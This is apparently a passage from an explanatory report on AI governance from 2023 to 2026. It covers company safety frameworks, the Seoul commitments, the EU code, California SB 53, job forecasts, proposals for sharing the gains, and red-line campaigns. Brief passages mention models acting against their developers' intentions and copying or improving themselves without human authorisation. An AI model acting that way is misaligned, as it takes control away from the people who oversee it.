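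The G7 added that organisations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that undermine democratic values, facilitate terrorism or pose "substantial risks" to safety, security and human rights. The code does not define "substantial", and governments asked developers to follow its eleven actions only in proportion to the risks. Companies did not sign the code individually, as they had the American commitments, so for a long time it was unclear who had accepted it.

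A reporting system has partly cleared that up. In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor the code. The OECD tested a questionnaire with 20 organisations in ten countries before launching it in February 2025. Organisations describe their practices in their own words, and the OECD publishes the answers in full. According to the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*, 19 organisations reported in the first round. UDLAP, a Mexican university, put the total at 24 by late 2025.

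In May 2026 the OECD launched a simpler version meant to attract small firms, with separate questions for organisations that build models and those that only use them. OECD (2026) lists more than 50 organisations that pledged to complete it, including OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and a preparatory school. This broadens the system, but few of the newcomers build the "most advanced AI systems" for which the G7 wrote the code.

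Nobody verifies the reports. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* notes that being on the OECD's list is not an endorsement or certification. A reader can learn from a report that a company tests its models with outside experts, but not whether those experts found the tests adequate. The free format also makes companies hard to compare, because one may describe a procedure step by step while another describes a general approach.

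### The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework

The Seoul commitments of 21 May 2024 were narrower and more demanding than the Hiroshima code. In AGORA's copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies repeated the White House promises almost heading by heading and added a new one, that each would publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, calls such a document a frontier safety policy.

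The companies agreed that, under the framework, each would assess a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Each would set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable unless the company reduces it, and give examples of such situations. It would explain how it planned to keep risks below the thresholds and what it would do if a model reached one. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

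That last promise has no exception for competition, but the companies kept other kinds of freedom. Each would choose its own thresholds, could change its approach if it published its reasons, and could withhold commercially sensitive information. They also promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risks, so a company could comply by stating that it involved no outsiders.

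OpenAI's policy, for example, describes a way in which a model might cause severe harm, such as helping someone release a dangerous virus, and then defines levels of capability. A model reaches the "High" level for biology if it gives meaningful help to a person with only basic training in making a known biological threat. It reaches "Critical" if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. Staff test the model against these definitions. At "High", OpenAI must have strong safeguards before it deploys the model. At "Critical", it must have them during development, even if it does not plan to release the model.

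Many signatories missed the deadline. The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, graded the 16 original signatories and found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Six received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. The group found the thresholds vague at every company. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, classes four of the ten as partly compliant and six as having fallen short.

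Four more companies joined the commitments after the summit, bringing the total to 20. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that twelve of them had published a policy by December 2025, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the other eight. IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI on its devices, but neither had published the promised policy on severe risks. Inflection, France's Mistral, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute and the Chinese companies 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu had published no framework.

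The Seoul commitments did not prompt all twelve policies. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind published its policy a few days before the summit. But Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025, as the deadline arrived. The timing is fairly good evidence that the commitments prompted these three, because the companies had promised a particular document by a particular date.

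METR also recorded what the policies contain. It introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, so it is not a neutral observer, but its tables mostly show whether a policy includes a given element.

| Element | Policies that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards when a model is released | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Thresholds based on capabilities | 9 |
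| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests meant to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

The policies of Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI contain no conditions for halting development, although all four companies had accepted the Seoul wording on not developing a model. Cohere's policy has no conditions for halting release either. It is less clear that the three policies without capability thresholds fall short, because the Seoul text also allowed thresholds based on estimates of risk or on safeguards.

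Even the best policies scored poorly in a stricter assessment. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve documents on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 34%, Cohere scored 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 51%.

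The numbers depend on a standard that the researchers' own organisation, SaferAI, helped develop, so the reasons for the low scores matter more. All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. An AI company that promises to avoid "severe" harm has set no limit that anyone can measure, whereas an airline regulator can compare accident rates with a fixed limit. The researchers also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like a pause, and that seven of the twelve had no role for internal auditors. They conclude that the documents are more useful to the companies' own staff than to outsiders trying to hold the companies to account.

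Stelling and colleagues also saw only what companies had disclosed, so they could not tell whether a company followed its own policy.

### From a published framework to a legal duty

The European Union was the first to attach penalties. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk, test their models, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Legislators had agreed on these duties before the Seoul summit, so the duties themselves did not come from it.

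Safety frameworks became part of EU regulation through the code of practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission and published in July 2025. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter must write a framework, give it to the Commission's AI Office and follow it. The developer can then use the code to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act.

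The code is more precise than the Seoul text. Its measure on thresholds, which METR reproduces, requires signatories to define measurable levels of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one level the model has not yet reached. Signatories must also normally have independent evaluators test their models. The code is weaker than the Seoul text on publication, since it never requires more than a public summary. Mistral had not published a framework by December 2025, but because it had signed the code, it had to give one to the AI Office.

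California made publishing a safety framework a legal duty for some AI developers with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and earn over $500 million a year. Each must write, publish and follow a framework that includes its thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

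Before releasing a new model, the developer must also publish a report that includes a summary of its risk assessments. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report catastrophic risks. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

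In the findings that open SB 53, the legislature noted that major developers had already voluntarily adopted and published frameworks, but that their reporting was not consistent enough to protect the public. This is explicit evidence that company practice influenced the law, though it does not show how much of that influence came from the Seoul promise and how much from the earlier policies of Anthropic and OpenAI.

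New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature passed a tougher version in June 2025, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the bill close to the Californian law. Developers will have to report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Illinois' SB 315 covers the same subject, so developers may have to meet a third state's requirements with much the same document.

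| Stage | Who must act | Duty concerning the framework | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | Publish one by February 2025 | Nobody officially | None |
| Company policy | The company | Follow its own rules | Mostly the company | None |
| EU AI Act and code | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Write one, submit it and follow it | AI Office | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
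| SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ calculations and $500 million in revenue | Publish one and follow it | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | Publish one and follow it | New state office and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |

For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the European figure of 3% comes to $600 million, while $1 million is less than half an hour's revenue. However, the European penalty applies to breaches of the Act, and the Commission could not impose fines on these developers until August 2026.

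Under SB 53 a company can break the law by breaking its own rules, so vague rules protect it. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. In February 2026, for example, the watchdog group that had graded the Seoul promises accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. OpenAI had treated a new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as "High" in cybersecurity, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework then required safeguards against the model acting against its developers' intentions. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, but admitted that the wording was ambiguous. Even so, the duty to publish made the group's argument possible, because the group could compare the release with a written rule.

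### Outside checks

An attorney general checking whether a company followed its framework depends heavily on what the company reports. Under SB 53, a framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the law doesn't require the developer to hire any. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues that outsiders often cannot tell whether companies follow their frameworks, and proposes independent reviews to check. At the time, only Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had promised to commission such reviews.

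Independent evaluators with no legal right to see a model also have to rely on the developer to grant access voluntarily. Four leading developers agreed at Bletchley to let governments test models before release. Six months later, three of them had not given Britain's institute the agreed access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

Two California measures from September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern outside checks on AI. Under SB 813 as state senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, the attorney general would approve private bodies to certify AI models, and a developer with a certificate could use it as a defence if sued over an injury or property damage. That would give developers a reason to submit to checks without a law requiring it. But developers would choose among the certifiers, who would have a reason to be lenient to win business,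 and an injured person might lose a case because a certifier had missed something.

The 2025 version of AB 1405, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would require people who audit AI systems to register with a state agency and would let the public report auditors' misconduct to it. Financial auditors work under similar supervision. But registration cannot make an inexperienced auditor competent, and no settled method yet exists for auditing a frontier model.

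### Anthropic's change to its pause pledge

One of the strongest company promises weakened while legal duties were growing. In its first policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards were not ready for them. In the third major version, which METR's *Published company policies* dates to February 2026, Anthropic dropped that pledge and said it would delay development only if it considered the risk of catastrophe significant and had a clear lead over its competitors.

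Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models. The company also said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that some of the security measures it had planned for later models were probably beyond any single company, and that governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped in 2023.

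In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models, with outside review in some cases, and a plan of safety goals. It also separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

Chris Painter, METR's policy director, thought the change showed that methods for assessing and reducing risk were falling behind the models' capabilities. He welcomed the emphasis on transparency but worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm. A simpler objection is that Anthropic kept its promise to pause only for situations where it is far ahead and pausing is easier, although the promise matters most when rivals are close.

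Its argument about competition is still serious, since a pause by one company would not stop the others, but every developer can make the same argument. Stelling and colleagues had warned two months earlier that several companies were measuring their risks against competitors' models, which could lower standards across the industry. OpenAI, for example, had reserved the right in April 2025 to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

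The revised policy is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments. Anthropic explained the changes publicly, as required, but in Seoul it had promised not to develop a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds, whatever its competitors did. California's SB 53 did not prevent the change, because it holds a developer to its current framework but lets it adopt a weaker one if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic had in any case published a separate framework for SB 53 and described its older policy as voluntary.

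### The federal orders of 2023 and 2026

The US federal government created a legal duty to report on AI models and later removed it. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the model weights, and the results of red-teaming. The order came three months after the White House commitments and turned parts of two voluntary promises into legal requirements.

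President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Wang and colleagues note that nobody cancelled the voluntary commitments, which by their own terms last until regulation replaces them. The companies were back in their position of summer 2023, except that the administration to which they had made their promises was gone. Two state laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, use the order's figure of 10²⁶ calculations.

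The new administration has also opposed state rules. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* lists a December 2025 executive order against the "inconsistent and costly" burden of varying state laws. An executive order can direct federal lawyers to challenge such laws in court, but it cannot repeal them.

According to the same document, the order of 2 June 2026 on voluntary early access to models directs officials to develop classified benchmarks for advanced cyber capabilities. Developers may assess their models against these benchmarks, and the results determine which models are "covered frontier models". Early access applies to these models, so that trusted partners can use them to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have the same models. The order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit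 for releasing a model.

Developers can decline to take part, whereas the reporting rule in Biden's 2023 order was compulsory. But access to a model lets officials test it themselves, while under the earlier rule they mostly received the developer's own results. The purpose is also narrower than that of the Seoul frameworks, since the benchmarks concern cyberattacks rather than biological weapons or loss of control.

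The framework remained confidential. On 9 September 2026, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish it in a letter released by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The signatories, who seldom agree on regulation, ranged from the progressive Center for American Progress to the free-market Americans for Prosperity. They argued that because the process lets the government deny or restrict the public's access to a model, the public should know the standards and procedures it uses. They also argued that if only the largest companies see the framework, smaller and open-source developers cannot prepare for it, and the large companies may shape it to suit themselves. Congress was also considering rules for frontier models and could not build on a framework that its members had not seen.

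The signatories accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold some parts of the framework. Publishing the test questions could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. Neither concern applies to basic facts such as which models the framework covers, how long a review lasts, who counts as a trusted partner and what happens when officials find a serious danger. Without these facts, outsiders can't tell whether a company that agreed to early access has kept its word.

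## What leaders said about jobs, wealth and market power

The safety commitments of 2023 and 2024 dealt with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and barely mentioned jobs or wealth. Business leaders argued about jobs and wealth mostly at the World Economic Forum, a Swiss foundation that has large companies as paying members and meets in Davos every January.

Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, made the "Fourth Industrial Revolution" the theme of its 2016 meeting. He used the term for the combination of AI, robotics, biotechnology and other fields that used to develop separately, which followed earlier revolutions driven by steam, then by electricity and mass production, then by computers. The Forum's *Shaping the Fourth Industrial Revolution to Benefit All* (2016) lists his fears, including growing inequality and governments that fail to regulate new technologies.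 In a December 2015 essay, he expected investors, shareholders and innovators to gain most, which would widen the gap between people who live from capital and people who live from wages. He did not propose a tax or a fund to narrow that gap. The Forum has usually recommended retraining.

### How the Forum counts jobs

The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs* (2016) forecast that current trends would eliminate 7.1 million jobs and create 2 million in 15 large economies between 2015 and 2020, a net loss of 5.1 million. Two-thirds of the eliminated jobs would be in office and administrative work.

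These numbers are based on the opinions of personnel directors and other executives at 371 companies, who estimated in 2015 how much each type of job would grow or shrink. The researchers then applied those percentages to the number of people doing such jobs in the 15 economies. This explains how the Forum could report a "modestly positive outlook" in most industries and still forecast a net loss. If 100 million people do office work and 10 million work in computing, a 5% fall in the first group removes 5 million jobs, while 3% growth in the second adds only 300,000. Only 7% of respondents named AI among the top trends affecting their industry.

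The forecast can't be checked against 2020 itself because the pandemic disrupted employment. The ILO, the UN's labour agency, estimates that the world lost 114 million jobs that year. OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) allows a rough test using earlier years. It covers 21 countries from 2012 to 2019, a different group of countries and a longer period than the forecast. Total employment grew in all 21, by 8.4% on average. The forecast for office work was partly right. Employment of "other clerical support workers" fell by 13.5%, more than in any other occupation, but employment of general and keyboard clerks grew faster than in the average occupation.

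Total employment figures cannot show whether the Forum was right. The net loss of 5.1 million jobs it predicted is less than 0.3% of the 1.86 billion workers in the 15 economies, so ordinary growth would hide it. The Forum also lacked comparable occupational data for China, which had 770 million of those workers.

Later editions swung between net gains and net losses:

| Edition | Employers surveyed | Jobs created | Jobs displaced | Net change | By |
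|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 371 | 2 million | 7.1 million | −5.1 million | 2020 |
| 2018 | Over 300 | 133 million | 75 million | +58 million | 2022 |
| 2020 | 291 | 97 million | 85 million | +12 million | 2025 |
| 2023 | 803 | 69 million | 83 million | −14 million | 2027 |
| 2025 | 1,043 | 170 million | 92 million | +78 million | 2030 |
| 2027 | Over 1,500 | 217 million | 128 million | +89 million | 2032 |

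The editions cover different countries and numbers of workers, so the table does not show a trend. The World Economic Forum's *Machines Will Do More Tasks Than Humans by 2025* (2018) attributes that year's change from a net loss to a net gain to businesses' better understanding of new technology. It reports that the surveyed companies expected to lose 984,000 jobs and gain 1.74 million, and that the researchers multiplied both figures by about 76 to estimate the totals. A change of 10,000 jobs in one large employer's forecast would therefore change the total by about 760,000. Oram's *The future of work goes beyond the predictions* (2018) criticises the Forum for studying a narrow part of the workforce.

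The method has since become more elaborate. In the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025), each employer names its main growing, shrinking and stable roles and estimates how much each will grow or shrink. For example, if 100 employers name cashiers, sixty might expect a fall of 20% on average, ten growth of 10%, and thirty no change. The weighted result is a fall of about 11%, which the researchers multiply by the ILO's count of cashiers worldwide. For China, they assume the same mix of occupations as elsewhere.

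The World Economic Forum published the newest edition, *The Future of Jobs Report 2027* (2026), on 3 December 2026. In it, employers expect AI to create and displace more jobs than any other trend, but with a net gain of only 0.4 million. IT-Online's *One in seven will be left behind despite 89m net new jobs* (2026) gives the underlying figures as about 19 million jobs created and 18 million displaced. The largest losses are among cashiers, at 11 million, and the largest gains are among farm workers, at 12 million. The farming figure deserves particular caution because the survey covers only companies with at least 500 employees, which excludes small farms and informal labour.

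Individual workers' prospects are worse than one would expect from the total. Of every 100 workers, 64 will need training by 2032 and 14 are unlikely to get it, up from 11 in the previous edition. Of the roles most similar to a shrinking one, 44% are also shrinking, and employers expect none of the surveyed roles similar to cashier to grow. Antena 3's *128 de milioane de locuri de muncă vor dispărea până în 2032* reports the researchers' warning that these are employers' expectations rather than firm forecasts, and that evidence of AI's effect on employment is so far inconclusive.

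### The dispute over office work

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects far more disruption. He told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. American unemployment was then 4.2%. He said AI companies and governments should stop "sugar-coating" what was coming.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejected this in Paris two weeks later, saying that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said. He argued that AI would change everyone's job and remove some, but that companies usually hire more people when they become more productive because they have more ideas than they can pursue. He said in July that jobs disappear if the world runs out of ideas. Huang sells chips to AI companies, so he has a commercial interest in optimism, and Amodei's warning is also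 an advertisement for how capable his product is.

They repeated their positions at Davos in January 2026. Amodei said he could already see the change in software, and that Anthropic might eventually need fewer junior and mid-level staff. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected AI to start affecting internships and junior jobs that year, but also to create new and more meaningful work. Huang talked about shortages of electricians, plumbers and construction workers to build data centres. Jamie Dimon, head of the bank JPMorgan Chase, said governments and companies might have to slow the introduction of AI to prevent unrest, and gave the example of lorry drivers losing their jobs all at once.

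Kristalina Georgieva, who runs the International Monetary Fund, compared AI's effect on the labour market to a tsunami. She said it would affect 40% of jobs worldwide and 60% in rich countries. These figures include jobs that AI improves, so they are consistent with either man's forecast.

Studies of what has happened so far also disagree. In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson and two Stanford colleagues used American payroll records to compare workers of the same age in different occupations. They found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% since late 2022, relative to the least exposed. Older workers in the same occupations had seen no such decline. In October, researchers at Yale and the Brookings Institution found no discernible disruption to the American labour market as a whole in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Anders Humlum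 and Emilie Vestergaard studied 25,000 Danish workers and ruled out average effects on pay or hours of more than about 2%. In March 2026, Anthropic's own economists found no systematic rise in unemployment among exposed workers, though hiring of young people into exposed occupations seemed to have slowed.

These results can be reconciled because young people in highly exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce, so they could lose a lot of work without much change in national figures. The cause is harder to establish because software companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose, which would also hurt junior programmers. The World Economic Forum's *In the age of AI, are human connections the new hiring advantage?* (2026) reports that entry-level roles have become more demanding, which is a different difficulty for young applicants.

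Amodei's forecast is far from what employers say they plan. They expect AI to displace 18 million jobs, about 1.2% of the 1.48 billion workers in the Forum's newest report. None of this refutes Amodei, because his five years run until 2030. He bases his forecast on what models will be able to do, while employers base theirs on how quickly they expect to reorganise their companies. If adoption is slow, as it was with earlier office technology, employers could be right for several years even if he is right about the models.

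### Proposals for sharing the gains

Almost every leader supports retraining as a remedy, partly because no one loses by it, but its record is disappointing. A large randomised evaluation of American job programmes found that offering people government-funded training did not raise their employment or earnings within 30 months. Employers also tend not to retrain the workers who most need it. In the Forum's 2018 survey, just over half planned to retrain only staff in key roles, and a third planned to retrain workers at risk.

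Other proposals would redistribute money. Amodei suggested in 2025 that the government might take about 3% of the revenue each time someone pays to use a model. On revenue of $100 billion, this tax would raise $3 billion, or about $9 for each person in the United States, which could pay for some retraining but could not replace many wages.

Sam Altman of OpenAI had proposed something much larger in 2021, an American Equity Fund. Companies above a certain size would pay 2.5% of their market value into the fund each year in shares, owners of private land would pay a similar tax, and every adult would receive a payment. A public fund of this kind gives people a claim on profits whether or not they have a job. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982.

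In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and five colleagues, working with the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, proposed the windfall clause, which relies on a company's promise instead of a tax. An AI company would sign a contract to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous, for example more than 1% of world economic output. They argued that companies should sign early, because promising profits that will probably never arrive costs little and earns goodwill.

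If the world economy produces $100 trillion a year, a clause might require a company to give nothing from its first $100 billion of annual profit, 1% of any profit between $100 billion and $1 trillion, and 20% of anything above that. A company with a profit of $2 trillion would owe $9 billion from the middle band and $200 billion from the top one, for a total of $209 billion, or about a tenth of its profit. The oil company Saudi Aramco made a profit of $161 billion in 2022, one of the largest annual profits in history, and would have owed $610 million.

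Such a contract needs someone with the right to sue, or the company could ignore it. The company could also move profits into subsidiaries that never signed. No leading developer has adopted a windfall clause, though OpenAI had something similar. From 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in, and anything above the cap would go to the non-profit that controlled the company. This fitted its charter, which promised not to concentrate power unduly. OpenAI removed the cap in its restructuring of October 2025, long before any investor had reached it. Altman said a cap made sense when one project seemed likely to dominate, but not with many successful competitors. In place of the returns above the cap, the non-profit received a stake then worth about $130 billion, or about 26% of the new company. If profits became enormous, this stake would give the non-profit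 a much smaller share of them than the cap would have.

The two companies have also published broader economic plans. In October 2025 Anthropic grouped policies by how severe the disruption from AI might be. It said grants for training workers and tax incentives for retaining them would be useful in almost any case. If displacement is moderate, governments could tax computing power or model output and pay displaced workers. If it is fast, they might set up national funds that own shares in AI. Anthropic presented these as ideas for research and did not endorse them all.

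OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) recommends a public wealth fund, higher taxes on capital relative to labour, trials of a 32-hour week without loss of pay, and benefits that expand automatically when more workers are displaced. The company's January 2025 blueprint focused on data centres, energy and competition with China. OpenAI and Anthropic are both far more specific than the Asilomar participants, who asked for prosperity to be shared broadly. But the only tax rate either has said it would accept is Amodei's 3%, and neither has promised to pay anything before a law requires it.

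### What unions and the Holy See said

Trade unions want a say in how employers use AI, as well as compensation afterwards. UNI Global Union, a federation of service workers' unions, published ten principles in December 2017 that included sharing the economic benefits and a "just transition" for people who lose their jobs. In April 2024, Britain's Trades Union Congress drafted a complete bill that would require employers to consult workers before using AI for important decisions about them, and would let workers ask for a human to review those decisions. In the United States, the AFL-CIO, the main union federation, launched a campaign in October 2025 for collective bargaining over AI and limits on its use to monitor or dismiss people.

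Company heads at Davos rarely mention that unions can also make binding rules without a legislature. American film and television writers struck for 148 days in 2023. Under the contract that ended the strike, studios cannot treat AI as a writer or make writers use it, and they must tell writers when material given to them came from AI. The writers could enforce these terms, unlike a statement of principles. But only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union, and entry-level office workers in private companies seldom do.

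Leo XIV, elected pope in May 2025, linked AI to labour from his first week. He told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly after Leo XIII, whose 1891 encyclical *Rerum Novarum* defended fair wages and workers' associations during the industrial revolution. He said AI posed new challenges to "human dignity, justice and labour". In an interview published that September, he warned of serious trouble if people automate the world and only a few have the means to live well. He also criticised the pay gap between executives and workers. Under his predecessor, the Vatican's doctrinal offices had warned in January 2025 that AI could deskill workers and subject them to automated surveillance.

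The Vatican differs from the Forum on what work is for. In Catholic teaching, work provides income, but it is also how people develop their abilities and take part in society. A dividend can replace only the income, so a country that paid generous dividends to millions of people who wanted work but had none would still have failed them. A narrower worry is that people who receive cash payments will stop working. In an American trial that Altman helped to fund, 1,000 people received $1,000 a month for three years. They worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group, so most did not stop working, but the trial took place in an economy where they could still find jobs.

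### What governments took up

Governments have mostly adopted retraining. In January 2026 Britain set a target of training 10 million workers in AI skills by 2030 and created a unit to study AI and work. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 provided for a research centre on the same subject. These public programmes create no duty for employers or developers.

The binding measures mainly concern how managers use software. The EU's AI Act treats systems for hiring, promotion and dismissal as high-risk and will require employers to tell workers about them. A 2024 EU directive requires a human to make any decision to close the account of a worker on a platform such as Uber. Illinois has banned discriminatory uses of AI in employment since January 2026. None of these laws prevents an employer from replacing its whole staff with AI.

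Few rules deal directly with replacing workers with AI. In March 2025, New York State added a box to its layoff notices for employers to tick if automation was a reason, and none ticked it in the first months. In a case published by the Beijing authorities in December 2025, arbitrators found that a company could not lawfully dismiss a man simply because AI could do his work. They applied existing labour law, under which adopting AI was the company's own choice and not an unforeseeable change. No large economy requires AI developers to pay into a fund for displaced workers.

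The contrast with model safety is clearest in California. Two weeks after signing SB 53, the law on safety frameworks, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 7, which would have required notice to workers and human review when employers relied on automated systems to discipline or dismiss people. He objected that it would burden any business using even harmless tools.

His reason points to one explanation for the gap. SB 53 applies to only a handful of companies, which had already written such frameworks, whereas a law on work affects every employer, and few had volunteered for it. Officials can also check whether a developer published a document more easily than they can tell whether a bank closed a call centre because of AI, falling demand or a move abroad. Sharing profits means taxation, which legislators contest more than disclosure, and most EU tax measures need every member state's consent. Many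 politicians also expect the jobs to come back, as they did after earlier technologies. This would justify waiting, but a tax or fund takes years to set up, and Amodei's shortest timetable would leave no time for that.

There have been more statements about market power in AI than decisions on it. In July 2024 the competition authorities of the EU, Britain and the United States jointly warned that a few companies could control the chips, data and expertise that AI developers need, and that partnerships could let large companies absorb competitors. In March 2025 Britain's authority decided that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft influenced OpenAI but did not control it.

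### Whether the winners should write the terms

Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock and co-chairs the Forum, said at Davos in 2026 that the first gains from AI were going to the owners of models, data and infrastructure. Those owners have written many of the proposals for sharing the gains, so they have chosen which remedies get discussed. A dividend or a wealth fund leaves them in control of the technology. Breaking up large companies or giving workers a veto over automation would take that control away, and neither proposal appears in the two companies' plans.

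OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was among the founding donors of Leading the Future, a campaign fund with over $100 million that opposes candidates who favour strict state regulation of AI. This strengthens the objection, because companies that support a tax in principle may never have to pay it if their leaders fund campaigns against candidates who favour regulation.

The companies reply that they see new capabilities months before anyone else, and that silence would be worse. OpenAI calls its proposals a starting point for democratic debate, and Anthropic has funded outside economists to test such ideas. Amodei argues that his warnings are not in his commercial interest. In a January 2026 essay, he supported progressive taxation and warned that private fortunes could become larger, relative to the economy, than any in history. He and Anthropic's other founders have pledged to give away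 80% of their wealth.

The reply is fair about publishing ideas, since legislators can still choose stronger ones. The pledge is a weaker answer. It is larger than most taxes would be, but the founders decide when to give and to whom, and workers who lose their jobs have no claim to the money.

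## Calls for red lines and a slower pace, 2025 and 2026

While companies were publishing plans to share the gains from AI, other people wanted governments to prohibit some kinds of AI or slow its development. The 2023 pause letter had not led any major laboratory to pause. In late 2025, scientists and public figures called for international prohibitions and a ban on superintelligence. In 2026, as AI agents broke into real companies' computers, laboratory employees, the head of Anthropic and more than 20 political leaders added their own proposals.

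### International red lines by the end of 2026

In September 2025, during the 80th session of the UN General Assembly, scientists and former politicians launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines, or outright prohibitions, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". The organisers were the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. Datamation's *Over 200 Leaders Urge Immediate Global AI Rules to Prevent Crisis* points out that earlier letters had called for pauses or voluntary pledges, whereas these signatories wanted binding international rules.

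By July 2026 more than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations had signed. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the economist Joseph Stiglitz, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic did not sign. The Chinese developer Z.ai, formerly called Zhipu, signed as a company, although it had missed the Seoul deadline for publishing a safety framework.

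The organisers left the choice of red lines to scientists and diplomats, and offered only examples. These covered both uses of AI, such as giving it authority to launch nuclear weapons, and things a system can do, such as copying or significantly improving itself "without explicit human authorization". That wording would not stop a company from ordering its models to design their successors, because the order would count as human authorisation.

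The same six subjects came up at all six workshops, which were held in five countries: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. The organisers see this as a sign of convergence, but people can agree that cyberattacks belong on the list and still disagree about how capable a model must be before a government bans it.

The campaign cites precedents to answer doubts about feasibility. One is the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an international body has overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. Another is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1975, which is less encouraging because it has no inspectors and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after signing it.

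Companies can also set their own red lines. According to the campaign, Anthropic refused in early 2026 to remove limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. More than a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI asked their companies to keep the same limits. But a company's refusal binds only that company, and the department can look for another supplier.

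### A ban on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which the institute describes as AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. It says the prohibition should last until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

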